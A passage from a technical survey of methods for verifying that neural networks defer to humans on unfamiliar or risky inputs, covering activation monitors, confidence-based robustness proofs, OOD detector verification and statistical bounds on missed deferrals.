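With a larger γ, the monitor warns less often but misses most errors. In a second test, on German traffic signs, a monitor for the stop sign warned on 32.92% of images at γ = 0 and on 4.58% at γ = 3. At γ = 3, the network had misclassified 54.54% of the images that triggered a warning. Both tests used validation images of the same kind as the training data, so they measure how well the monitor finds mistakes on familiar inputs, not how often it warns on unfamiliar ones.

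Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka point out that a warning always means that no training image of that class produced a similar pattern. This is true by construction, but it doesn't follow that the input is unfamiliar, as the false alarms show, or that an input without a warning is familiar.

### A proof that depends on the monitor

Besides giving warnings, a monitor can support a proof, which can assume that the monitor has raised no warning. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) developed this idea in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* for an Audi driving network that reads camera images and outputs the car's next waypoint and orientation. They wanted to prove statements such as "when the road bends right, the network never suggests steering far left". The images have too many pixels for a verifier to handle, and nobody can write "the road bends right" as constraints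 on those pixels.

Their solution analyses only the last few layers:

1. Choose a layer near the output and run the training images through the network.
2. Record the smallest and largest value of each neuron in that layer. These ranges form a box S.
3. Prove that no combination of values in S leads to an unsafe output.
4. In use, check whether the values for each new image lie in S, and raise a warning if they don't.

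Together these steps form an assume-guarantee proof that the monitor warns on every possible image that produces an unsafe output. If the system hands over to a human at each warning, it defers on every image whose activations fall outside the recorded ranges.

A plain box is often too large for the proof to succeed, so Cheng, Huang and colleagues sometimes also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons' values. Suppose the values v₁ and v₂ both range from 0 to 1 in training, the rest of the network computes 3v₁ − 2v₂, and outputs above 2 are unsafe. The box allows v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0, which gives 3, so the proof fails. If v₁ never exceeded v₂ by more than 0.2 in training, the monitor can also check that new inputs stay within this limit. The output, which equals v₁ + 2(v₁ − v₂), is then at most 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, and the proof succeeds.

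To specify "the road bends right", Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained a small extra classifier on the same layer, using human labels, and added its output to the query. The proof then covers only images that this classifier recognises as right bends. If the classifier can make mistakes, they replace the full guarantee with one that holds with probability 1 − γ, where γ now stands for the probability that an image shows a right bend and the classifier misses it.

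This number can be misleading when the condition is rare, as it usually is for deferral. Suppose 1% of images show the condition and the extra classifier misses half of them. Then γ is 0.5% and the guarantee has a probability of 99.5%, even though the proof leaves out half of the images it was meant to cover.

On the Audi network, the method proved that the network never outputs steering far left on a right bend. It could not prove that the network never outputs going straight, and Cheng, Huang and colleagues suspect the network itself was the reason. For other conditions, such as vehicles in adjacent lanes, the extra classifier did little better than chance. The researchers explain that layers near the output discard information irrelevant to the output. Such a layer may therefore lack the information a designer needs to detect unfamiliar scenes.

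The paper reports no false-alarm rate, but one can bound it. Suppose engineers record the ranges of k neurons on n images not used for training. A new image from the same distribution falls outside any one neuron's range with probability at most 2/(n + 1), because the neuron's activation would have to be the largest or smallest of n + 1 values. The chance of any warning is therefore at most 2k/(n + 1). With 100 neurons and 10,000 images, this bound is 2%, and also recording the ranges of the 99 differences between neighbouring neurons raises it to 4%. The bound does not apply if the ranges come from the training images, as in the Audi experiment, because training may have fitted the network's activations to those images.

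No similar bound exists for missed novelty. The tutorial *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) shows how a single box can include unfamiliar activations that lie between clusters of familiar ones. One remedy is to cluster the activations and draw a box around each cluster. If the activations of two neurons fall in two unit squares at opposite corners of a 10 × 10 square, one box has an area of 100, while two boxes have a combined area of 2. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) uses this reduction in space to tune the number of clusters. Smaller boxes also make the proof easier, but the monitor may warn more often on ordinary inputs.

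Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan conclude that the field has no rigorous method for designing and validating detectors of unfamiliar inputs. They give their own tutorial as an example, since it uses clothing images as the only unfamiliar inputs for a digit classifier.

### Whether measuring the model answers the objection

A proof with a learned model in its specification is only as good as that model. Counterexamples can help to show which model failed. The classifier is at fault if the verifier returns a realistic 7 that it gets wrong, and the density model is at fault if the verifier returns static that it counts as typical. But a successful proof returns no counterexample, so it gives no sign that the region left out inputs that mattered.

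Abu Zaid and colleagues propose measuring the model's error and correcting for it by adjusting the radius until the set contains the intended share of a held-out sample, for example 95% of 1,000 digits. A proof over this set covers those 950 digits and infinitely many variants of them, so it establishes more than a test on the same sample would.

Measuring coverage on familiar data works well for a property of typical inputs, because the designer wants to know how much of the familiar distribution the proof covers. For deferral, the same measurement gives only the share of familiar inputs that the network would needlessly hand over. Suppose two flows each place 950 of the 1,000 digits inside their 95% sets, but one also places most handwritten letters inside while the other places them outside. Both flows have the same coverage on digits, even though their deferral regions differ on the letters,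 where deferral matters.

The objection applies less to the assume-guarantee proof, at least when the query contains no extra classifier. The statement "either the monitor warns or the output is not unsafe" is true for any box S over which the proof succeeds, even one based on bad data. A poor box leads to false alarms or a failed proof. One could use a flow in the same way, with ordinary code that computes F⁻¹(x) for each input and defers when its norm is above the chosen radius. The system would then defer throughout the low-density region by construction, so the verifier would only have to check the network's behaviour on the remaining inputs.

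But an unfamiliar input can still have ordinary activations or a small latent norm. The system then acts on it, and the theorem guarantees only that the output avoids what the designer listed as unsafe. For a driving network, a guarantee such as "never steer far left on a right bend" may be useful even on an unfamiliar road. A diagnostic network has no comparable list of unsafe outputs, because any of its labels could be wrong for a disease that was not in its training data.

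## Proving properties of the network's own confidence and of a detector's verdict

A designer can avoid describing the region by stating the condition in terms of the network's own output. The simplest version is "for every input, if confidence is at most 0.9, the system defers". This covers every possible input and needs no data, but it is true by construction. The system defers exactly when its confidence is at most 0.9, so a network with random weights would satisfy it.

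To state a property that a network can fail to satisfy, one has to compare the network's output with something else. Published methods compare it with the network's own output on a nearby input, or with another network's output on the same input.

### Confident inputs near a change of class

A network that predicts more than one class on a box cannot satisfy the requirement that any two inputs within a distance ε of each other get the same class, because two inputs on opposite sides of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close.

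Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, avoid the problem by adding a confidence threshold κ:

for all x, x′: if |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every i, and confidence at x is above κ, then x and x′ get the same class.

This is a 2-safety property because a counterexample consists of two runs of the network. Equivalently, if some input within ε of x gets a different class, then confidence at x is at most κ, so a system that defers when confidence is κ or lower will defer on x. A proof therefore guarantees deferral everywhere within ε of a boundary between predicted classes. The network's weights determine where those boundaries lie, so nobody has to write the region down.

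In the blood test, the network with a logit gap of 4x changes class at x = 0, and its confidence passes 0.9 at a distance of 0.549 from that point, so the property holds for κ = 0.9 and any ε up to 0.549. If the gap is 40x, confidence passes 0.9 only 0.055 from the class change, so the property fails for κ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1.

Like the earlier proofs about this network, this result doesn't depend on the patient data. The property also lets the network act on a reading of 10, because the class doesn't change near that reading.

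### Checking two runs in one query

An ordinary verifier checks one run at a time. To compare two runs, Athavale and colleagues use self-composition, which places two copies of the network side by side and treats them as one larger network. The first copy receives x and the second receives x′. Linear inequalities on the combined input require x and x′ to be close, so the question becomes a standard verification query. The drawback is that the number of ReLUs doubles.

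The verifier they use, Marabou, cannot handle the softmax function, so they bound it. Write g for the lead of the top logit over the runner-up, and n for the number of classes. Then

1 / (1 + (n − 1)·e^(−g)) ≤ confidence ≤ 1 / (1 + e^(−g)).

The upper bound is exact when the other classes have negligible probability, and the lower bound is exact when they all tie with the runner-up. The printed lower bound has a plus sign before log(n − 1), but the derivation gives a minus, which is the sign to use in an implementation. The paper then replaces the curve 1 / (1 + e^(−g)) with 35 straight segments.

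With two classes the bounds coincide. Otherwise they can differ by up to

(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)²,

which is 0.17 for three classes, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. To certify a threshold κ, one has to run the analysis at κ minus this error. The soundness theorem also requires the approximate confidence to be above 0.5, so with ten classes it can't certify any threshold below 1. Athavale and colleagues describe their method as limited to networks with two to five outputs.

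They tested it on small networks trained on tables of personal data. A network that rates loan applicants as good or bad risks had counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7, and Marabou proved the property above 0.75. They also checked a fairness version, in which x and x′ must differ in a sensitive attribute such as ethnicity and nearly agree on everything else. For a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about whether defendants reoffend, the fairness property for ethnicity holds above a threshold of 0.999. It fails below 0.969, the confidence of the counterexample that Marabou found, and the method can't determine whether it holds between those two values. A system with a threshold of 0.999 would therefore defer on every defendant whose predicted class could change with ethnicity alone.

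### Following the difference between two runs

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, weaken the property to suit systems that defer. Their symmetric version applies only when confidence is above κ at both x and x′. Suppose a network is 95% confident that an image shows a dog, and changing a few pixels makes it answer "cat" with 60% confidence. The original property counts this as a violation, but a system with a threshold of 80% would defer on the second image, so it would not output the wrong answer.

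The symmetric version guarantees that any two inputs on which the system acts and gives different answers are more than ε apart. In the blood test, the confident regions start at −0.549 and 0.549, so the guarantee holds for any ε up to 1.098, twice the limit of the original property.

The tool TwoSafe uses zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points you can reach from a centre point by adding fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. Two coordinates can share a generator, so a zonotope, unlike a box, can represent that they rise and fall together. TwoSafe computes the effect of a linear layer on a zonotope exactly, but each ReLU whose input may be positive or negative adds a generator to cover the approximation error.

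TwoSafe passes three zonotopes through the network together, one for each run and one for the difference between the runs. For example, the neuron h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) from the earlier two-neuron network lies between 0 and 1 in each run when both inputs do, so comparing the two ranges shows only that its values in the two runs differ by at most 1. But if each input changes by at most 0.1 between the runs, then x₁ − x₂ changes by at most 0.2, and so does h₂, because a ReLU never enlarges a difference.

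The starting zonotopes have to contain every pair of inputs within ε and no others. For an input between 0 and 1 with ε = 0.1, TwoSafe writes

x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b, x′ = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c,

where a, b and c each range from −1 to 1. The shared a moves both inputs together, while b and c separate them by at most 0.1.

When the bounds are too loose, TwoSafe splits the range of a generator and tries each part. Splitting the generator a at 0 gives two overlapping parts, one with inputs up to 0.55 and the other with inputs from 0.45. The first part contains the pair 0.48 and 0.52. Cutting the input range itself at 0.5 would lose such pairs, because their inputs lie on opposite sides of the cut. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues checked the proofs for the encoding and the splitting in Isabelle, a proof assistant.

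TwoSafe treats an input as confident if its top logit leads every other by at least ln(κ/(1 − κ)). This includes every input with confidence above κ, so the proofs remain sound. It also includes some inputs with lower confidence, as low as 69% with five classes and κ = 0.9, so some proofs fail needlessly.

The table gives the lowest threshold that TwoSafe proved within two hours, out of those tried between 0.6 and 0.99.

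| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ε | Original property | Symmetric property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Particle classification at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Activity recognition from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Activity recognition from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

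The last row is the strongest result. It covers the whole normalised range of all 561 inputs, and ε is 1/200 of that range. With the same ε and a threshold of 0.6, TwoSafe found a counterexample to the symmetric property.

The ACAS Xu proofs cover much less than the word "global" in the title suggests. The inputs are scaled to lie between −1 and 1, but the proofs apply only to a box in which two inputs span intervals 0.05 wide and a third spans 0.08. Even within this box, lowering the threshold made the proofs take much longer. Proving the symmetric property took 2,838 splits and 146 seconds at a threshold of 0.99, and 168,798 splits and 6,914 seconds at 0.6.

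### When no input reaches the threshold

Both properties hold trivially if no input in the region has confidence above κ. A network that gives every class the same probability satisfies both at every threshold and every ε, and a system built on it defers on every input. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues acknowledge that low-confidence networks can be "vacuously safe", but they treat this as a calibration problem and leave it to other research.

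Athavale, Teuber and colleagues did a quick check for inputs with confidence above the threshold by running the network on the centres of the zonotopes. They found one for every benchmark except ACAS Xu, so the ACAS Xu proofs may apply to no inputs. The falling number of splits at higher thresholds doesn't settle the question, because a proof gets easier as fewer inputs qualify and is easiest when none do.

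A designer can test for vacuity more thoroughly in two steps:

1. Run the network on real data and look for inputs with confidence above κ. One is enough to show that the threshold can be reached.
2. If none turns up, ask the verifier whether any input in the region has a top logit that leads all the others by more than ln(κ/(1 − κ)). "Unsat" proves that no input reaches the threshold, so the earlier proof is vacuous.

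If the answer is "sat", the designer still has to run the network on the input found, because with more than two classes the network's confidence may be below κ. Requiring a lead above ln(κ/(1 − κ)) + ln(n − 1) guarantees confidence above κ. With five classes and κ = 0.9, the required lead is 3.58.

The symmetric property constrains a network only if the network confidently predicts at least two classes. If it sometimes predicts "healthy" with high confidence but never "sick", no two confident predictions can disagree, so the property holds for any ε.

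A proof that holds for a very large ε is another warning sign. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues report that the loan network is robust above a confidence of 0.75 at every distance they tried, up to 1.0. If its inputs run from 0 to 1, every input is within 1.0 of every other. A single input with confidence above 0.75 would then require the network to assign every input to the same class, but the counterexamples at lower thresholds show that it predicts both classes. With that scaling, the proof can succeed only because no applicant gets a confidence above 0.75.

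### Networks that agree over a stated domain

The other comparison is between networks trained separately for the same task. In *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024) use a verifier to find how far two such networks can disagree. They join the networks so that both receive the same input, and ask the verifier whether any input in a chosen domain makes the outputs differ by at least α. Each answer gives a lower or upper bound on the largest disagreement, so a binary search over α finds it to any desired accuracy.

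For example, suppose one network computes x₁ + x₂ and another computes 1.01x₁ + x₂. Their outputs differ by at most 0.1 on inputs between −10 and 10, which a test could easily miss, but by up to 10 on inputs between −1,000 and 1,000.

Amir and colleagues use these values to choose networks that will work outside their training range. They hypothesize that good networks will agree with one another, while bad ones will fail in different ways. They score each network by its average worst-case disagreement with the others, remove the 25% with the highest scores, and repeat. The designer supplies the domain as a range for each input.

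This method was tested on three control tasks and one arithmetic task. All the networks did well on familiar inputs. Each network was run on samples from the new domain to find out which ones failed there.

| Task | Change from training | Networks that failed | Networks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | Platform extends to ±10 instead of ±2.4 | 11 of 16 | 3 |
| Driving a car out of a valley | Longer track, farther goal and a fast start in the wrong direction | 4 of 16 | 5 |
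| Controlling Internet congestion | Initial sending rate up to 8 times the link's capacity, instead of 1.5 | 9 of 16 | 3 |
| Adding two of ten numbers | Numbers up to ±1,000 instead of ±10 | 5 of 10 | 3 |

Every network the method kept worked in the new domain. The cart and congestion results are good evidence for the hypothesis, because most of the networks failed there and could have outvoted the rest if they had failed in the same way. The arithmetic test was easier, since Amir and colleagues built the pool from the five best and five worst of 50 networks. The method also discarded some good networks, including 7 of the 12 in the valley task.

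The result can mislead a designer who wants deferral. Some systems run several networks and defer when they disagree. A proof that the networks agree throughout an unfamiliar domain shows that such a system would never defer there. Never deferring is fine if the networks are right, but their agreement doesn't show that they are. In the blood test, for example, the logistic regressions all agree on a reading of 10, even if the instrument is broken.

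### Whether a detector's verdict is stable

A separate OOD detector needs its own proofs because rotating a scan slightly or dimming the light might change its verdict. Many detectors also use formulas that standard verifiers don't support. *Verification on Out-of-Distribution Detectors Under Natural Perturbations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a tool called Vood, which needs only the detector's scores.

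The input region here is the set of images produced by, for example, rotating a given image up to 10 degrees in either direction. This region is a curve through pixel space rather than a ball, so a verifier can search over the angle alone. Zhang and colleagues prove that most detectors' scores are Lipschitz continuous under such changes, meaning that some constant limits how fast the score can change.

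Suppose a system defers when its score is above 0.5, and the score is at least 0.62 at every whole degree from −10 to 10. Every angle in that range is within half a degree of a whole degree. If the score changes by at most 0.2 per degree, it can therefore fall by at most 0.1, to 0.52, and the system defers at every angle in the range. If the true limit is 0.3 per degree, the score could fall to 0.47 and the proof fails.

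When several changes combine, such as rotation and lighting, Vood searches along a space-filling curve, a single line that passes close to every combination of settings. *Robustness Verification on Learning-enabled Systems with Provable Guarantees* (Zhang, 2024), the thesis that introduced Vood, also covers random noise. Zhang and colleagues report that Vood is more accurate and faster than the baselines they compared it with.

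The weak point is the constant, because Zhang and colleagues prove that it exists but estimate its value from samples, using extreme value theory, and then apply a safety factor. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes how CLEVER, an earlier method, makes such an estimate. CLEVER samples how steep the function is at points near the input, fits a distribution to the largest values, and takes the upper end of that distribution as the constant. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compared CLEVER with a method that gives proved bounds, and found that CLEVER's estimates were almost always slightly too low, by about 1% on average.

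A safety factor easily covers an error of 1% but may not cover a short, steep stretch that no sample hit. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) concludes that CLEVER has "a soundness problem" for this reason. A Vood certificate is closer to a statistical result than to a sound verifier's proof, although Zhang and colleagues call Vood's guarantees provable.

Even an exact constant would show only that the verdict is stable. For example, a detector that gives every image a score of 0 always reports "familiar" and never hands a case to a human. Its score never changes, so the constant is 0 and a verifier can prove at once that no rotation or change of lighting affects any verdict.

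Real detectors can likewise be stable but wrong. Li and colleagues' network for classifying aeroplanes, cats and trucks produced nearly the same features for dogs as for cats, so a detector based on those features might accept a photograph of a dog at every angle. A proof of stability would then show that the detector makes the same mistake at every angle. The proof is more useful when it starts from a known outlier that the detector correctly flags, as with the balls around outliers.

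### Whether a certificate is a sign of familiarity

One could also run a verifier on each new input and defer when it can't prove that the predicted class stays the same for all nearby inputs. Franco, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*.

Requiring a small certified margin worked well for catching errors on familiar images. On ten classes of German traffic signs, it removed about 75% of the misclassified images and only about 11% of the correctly classified ones. Misclassified images tend to lie close to a boundary between classes, where certificates fail.

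Unfamiliar inputs can lie far from a decision boundary. In the blood test, the predicted class at a reading x stays the same within a distance of |x|, so an ordinary reading of 0.5 gets a certified radius of 0.5 and a reading of 10 gets one of 10. Franco, Lorenz and colleagues build on the theorem of Hein and colleagues to prove that ReLU classifiers typically behave this way. Along almost every ray from the origin, an input far enough out gets a certificate, provided the ball around it fits inside a single linear piece of the network. In their example, the certified radius grew in proportion to the distance from the origin. They note that images can't get this far out.

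They then measured how well certificates separate familiar from unfamiliar images, treating a larger certified radius as a sign of familiarity. With handwritten digits as the familiar data, AUC ranged from 78 to 94. On one network, certificates detected cursive Japanese characters with an AUC of 90.2, slightly better than any standard detector they tried. On most of the other digit tests, at least one standard detector did better.

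The traffic-sign results were much worse. For networks trained with attacks or random noise, AUC was between 55 and 72. For a network trained with outlier exposure, it was 18.9 on CIFAR-10 photographs, 20.1 on CIFAR-100 and 34.2 on house numbers. These values are far below 50, so the verifier certified larger radii for the unfamiliar images than for the traffic signs. A system that deferred when certification failed would have acted on the unfamiliar photographs while deferring on the signs it was trained to classify.

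The same network's plain confidence had an AUC of about 98 on all three sets. Outlier exposure had trained the network to give unfamiliar images nearly equal probabilities for every class, but one class was still slightly more probable than the rest, and it could remain so throughout the ball. A certificate depends only on which class is most probable, so it does not reflect the low confidence that would have made the system defer.

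## Relating a verified region to the inputs met in use

A proof that a network defers throughout a region doesn't show what fraction of the cases that need a human fall in that region. A designer can estimate that fraction from a sample of cases met in use, once experts have judged which of them the network should hand over.

Let A be the region where a verifier has proved deferral, and let B be the set of cases that the experts would want deferred. A missed deferral is a case in B on which the network acts. The network never acts in A, so every missed deferral lies in B but outside A, and

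P(missed deferral) ≤ P(in B and outside A).

The probability on the right depends on the distribution of inputs in use, which the verifier doesn't have. To estimate it, the designer draws fresh inputs, asks the experts which belong to B, and checks which of those satisfy the constraints that define A.

### Counting the cases outside the proof

Suppose a hospital draws 3,000 fresh cases at random and gets these counts.

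| | Should be deferred (B) | Should be answered |
|---|---|---|
| Inside A, where the network provably defers | 48 | 90 |
| Outside A, network defers | 9 | 57 |
| Outside A, network acts | 3 | 2,793 |

Twelve cases in B, or 0.4% of the sample, lie outside A. The true share could be higher, so the designer reports a 95% upper bound of about 0.65%. This is the largest share at which a sample of this size would contain 12 or fewer such cases at least 5% of the time. If the sample had contained no such case, the bound would be the p that solves (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, about 0.1%. In general, finding none in n cases gives a bound of about 3/n.

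These percentages are shares of all inputs, which can mislead when B is rare. If B makes up 0.1% of inputs, a sample of 3,000 has a 5% chance of containing no case in B, so a bound of 0.1% is compatible with a region A that covers none of B. The designer should also report how much of B the region covers. In the table, 12 of the 60 cases in B lie outside A. The 95% upper bound on that share is about 30%, so A covers at least about 70% of B.

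The designer must fix A before looking at the sample. Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, assume the same when they use a verified region to tighten a bound on a network's error. Suppose the designer instead looks at the 12 cases outside A, proves deferral in a small ball around each of the 9 on which the network defers, and adds those balls to A. The count drops from 12 to 3, and the bound appears to drop from 0.65% to 0.26%. But the balls cover so few other inputs that the next 3,000 cases will probably again include about 12 cases in B but outside A.

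The designer must also fix the sample size in advance. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, explain that if sampling stops as soon as an interval looks satisfactory, the interval will be wrong more often than its stated confidence allows. They instead use wider intervals that stay valid whenever sampling stops.

### What the proof adds to a test

The hospital could skip the region, run the network on the same 3,000 cases and count the missed deferrals. There are 3, which gives an upper bound of 0.26%, lower than the 0.65% obtained with the region. Every missed deferral is a case in B outside A, so the direct count can never exceed the count of such cases, and the proof does not improve the estimate of today's rate of missed deferrals.

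Verification is valuable because its guarantee holds for each input inside A under any distribution of inputs, even one that an adversary controls. Outside A, the repeated-submission attack that Goldwasser and colleagues simulated needs only one missed deferral, so a low average rate of missed deferrals on the hospital's own cases gives no protection.

Statistical certificates often exclude malicious inputs. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that regulators certify AI systems with a statistical test of their failure rate. By analogy with aviation, they limit the certificate to failures that arise from the model itself under random variation, so it doesn't cover attacks.

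In some settings a proof also reduces the number of samples needed. Ray and Thakkar study ordinary programs whose input distribution is known. In one of their examples, small integers are much more common than large ones, and a solver proves that the program is safe on every input below 50. Those inputs account for 99.43% of the probability, so only the remaining 0.57% needs sampling. If w is the share of inputs without a proof, showing that failures are rarer than τ takes about 3w/τ samples instead of 3/τ. For a τ of one in a billion and a w of 0.1%, that is 3 million samples instead of 3 billion.

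For deferral, the sample shrinks only slightly, because A can't contain a larger share of the inputs than the network defers on. In the table, A contains 4.6% of the cases, so w is 95.4% and the sample shrinks by less than 5%. To reduce w further, the designer would have to prove that most of the other inputs don't belong to B. A verifier can't prove this, because membership in B depends on the experts' judgement, not on the network's output.

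Walker and Lomuscio's formula for combining a test with a verified region should not be used as printed. The proof omits test cases inside the region from a sum, treating their contribution as zero, when each contributes the network's true error rate. Suppose the region holds half of all inputs and the network is wrong on all the others. With test sets of 10,000 cases, the formula's error limit should fail for at most one set in a million, but it fails for about nine in a million.

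### When the distribution of inputs changes

The sample comes from a distribution P, and later inputs come from a distribution Q. If Q is at most five times as dense as P everywhere, then every set of inputs is at most five times as probable under Q as under P. This includes the part of B outside A, so a bound of 0.1% on its probability under P becomes 0.5% under Q, and a bound of 0.65% becomes 3.2%. The confidence stays at 95%.

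Without a limit on the ratio, the bound no longer holds. Q could consist entirely of cases in B but outside A, for example if a clinic starts to receive patients with a disease that never appeared in the sample. The rate of missed deferrals could then be as high as 100%.

With the proof, the designer has to assume less, because the limit on the ratio is needed only for cases in B outside A. Suppose one kind of input in A rises from 0.1% of cases to 5%, and all other kinds become slightly rarer in proportion. Q is now 50 times as dense as P on that kind of input, so the direct test's bound of 0.26% has to be multiplied by 50, to 13%. The bound based on the region stays below 0.65%, because the inputs that became more common all lie in A. Testing that kind of input separately wouldn't have helped much, since a sample of 3,000 would contain only about three of them.

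A designer who assumes a factor of five needs a reason for choosing it. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) notes that the true ratio is usually unknown in practice, and cites evidence that corrections based on an estimated ratio can be unstable even when the shift seems minor. For an entirely new kind of input, the ratio has no finite limit, because the density under P is zero. Any finite factor therefore excludes these inputs, which are the ones many designers want the network to defer on. Fang and colleagues conclude that there may be no algorithm that can detect them in every setting.

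Research on statistical verification has often assumed that the data distribution stays fixed. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) notes this assumption in earlier methods for systems with learned components, and extends runtime verification of multi-agent systems to distributions that shift.

One can also keep the results for different parts of the input space separate. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the input space into small cells and estimate the classifier's robustness in each. They then weight these estimates by how often inputs fall in each cell during use, which gives a probability of misclassification per input with a confidence level. If the frequencies change, the estimates can stay the same, but someone still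 has to measure the new frequencies and update the weights.

### A guarantee about the wrong error

Prashant and Easwaran (2022), in *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection*, set out to bound how often a detector accepts an unfamiliar image. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct": with confidence 1 − δ, the error rate is at most ε. Their method works as follows:

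1. Train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a few numbers (here 16) and reconstructs the image from them. The training set was 1,600 pictures from the driving simulator CARLA, all of one stretch of road in dry, bright conditions.
2. Compress 200 of these pictures and measure how densely their codes cluster around each one.
3. Set a density threshold that about 2.75% of the 200 codes fail, and flag any image whose code lies in a sparser place.
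4. Draw N random codes from the distribution that the autoencoder learned, count how many the detector flags, and compute ε from that count.

With a million random codes and δ = 10⁻⁶, the detector flagged 43,235, and the reported ε was 0.0433.

The codes in step 4 represent familiar images, so the count measures false alarms, not missed outliers. Prashant and Easwaran want to know the probability that an accepted image is unfamiliar. They acknowledge that sampling unfamiliar images is infeasible and reformulate the problem so that it needs only the learned distribution. But the share of familiar images that a detector accepts isn't enough to determine what fraction of accepted images are unfamiliar, because that also depends on how common unfamiliar images are and how many of them the detector accepts.

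A detector that accepts every image would flag none of the million codes, so the formula would give an ε of about 0.00003 even though the detector would miss every outlier. The published results include no detection rate for rainy or dark scenes, which the experiment defined as out-of-distribution.

Even as a bound on false alarms, the result has two weaknesses. It covers random codes from the autoencoder's distribution, but real images may produce different codes. The formula also reduces the count by 2.75% to allow for mistaken flags, so with enough samples ε falls below the share of codes the detector flagged.

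Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, apply a similar idea to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. Five autoencoders learn to reconstruct the environment's next state from the current one. The detector sets a threshold from their reconstruction errors in the training environment and, in use, flags a step when all five errors reach it. The paper states that this guarantees a true positive rate of 1 − δ, meaning the detector catches at least that share of out-of-distribution steps.

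The threshold again comes only from familiar data. In the printed algorithm, δ = 0.05 sets it at the 5th percentile of the training errors, so a detector with one autoencoder would flag about 95% of ordinary steps. It would also flag at least 95% of unfamiliar steps if their errors tend to be larger than ordinary ones, but calibration on familiar data can't confirm that they are. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing a high detection rate brings many false alarms, and they use several autoencoders to reduce them. If the errors from the five autoencoders were independent, the detector would still flag 77% of ordinary steps.

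The detector ranked steps fairly well. In 2,000 episodes on each of four simulated control tasks, with changes such as different gravity or random disturbances to the agent's actions, its overall AUC was between 0.76 and 0.88, higher than that of the four comparison detectors. These results don't test the claimed detection rate at any particular threshold.

### Sampling from a distribution that the user supplies

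*SAVER* (Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for checking that a network's output lies in a chosen set with at least a chosen probability. The user supplies the input distribution as a sampling function or simulator. For each sample, the tool computes the signed distance from the output to the edge of the set, negative inside and positive outside. If the requirement fails, these distances show how much larger the set would have to be to meet it.

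SAVER offers two ways to choose the sample size. One uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality to estimate the whole distribution of distances to within ε, which takes ln(2/β)/(2ε²) samples for confidence 1 − β. The other, scenario optimization, uses only the largest distance in the sample and needs far fewer samples. The table gives the sample sizes for 99.9% confidence.

| Requirement | Required probability | Samples with DKW | Samples with scenario optimization | Result |
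|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of a small network stays within 20,000 of the origin | 99.9% | 3,800,452 | 12,510 | Met |
| Digit classifier still reads a 7 after random noise | 99% | 38,005 | 1,251 | Not met |
| Taxiing aircraft is within 1 metre of the centreline after 100 metres | 90% | 381 | 126 | Not met |

For the aircraft, the DKW method widened the permitted band by 0.9 metres on each side, and scenario optimization widened it by 1.25 metres. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues chose the 0.9-metre figure so that 90% of the sampled runs complied, but with ε = 0.1 this guarantees only that 80% of all runs do.

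A designer who only wants a yes-or-no answer can use the simpler calculation for zero failures. For the first requirement, 6,905 samples without a failure would be enough.

To apply SAVER to deferral, the designer would define the required set as the outputs where the defer value is largest, and supply a function that samples cases from B. That function has to produce rare diseases and unfamiliar scans as often as they will occur among the cases that need a human. SAVER's guarantee applies to the distribution the function samples from, so the designer faces the same difficulty in sampling from B as in defining it.

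### Separate bounds for a monitor's boxes

In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) argue that guaranteeing zero failures is infeasible in practice for safety-critical systems with learned components, because the environment is too uncertain. They propose a statistical guarantee for a network with a runtime monitor. The monitor groups recorded activations into boxes, like the activation monitors described earlier. It accepts a new input if its activations fall in a box of correct decisions and rejects it if they fall in a box of errors.

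The proposal involves two bounds, one on the error rate inside each box and one on how often future inputs will fall in any box. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two to future work and report no experiment.

If the system defers on everything outside the boxes of correct decisions, its error rate on accepted inputs is a weighted average of the error rates in those boxes, so it can't exceed the largest of their bounds. This guarantee holds even if the share of inputs landing in each box changes, but it may not hold if the inputs within a box change.

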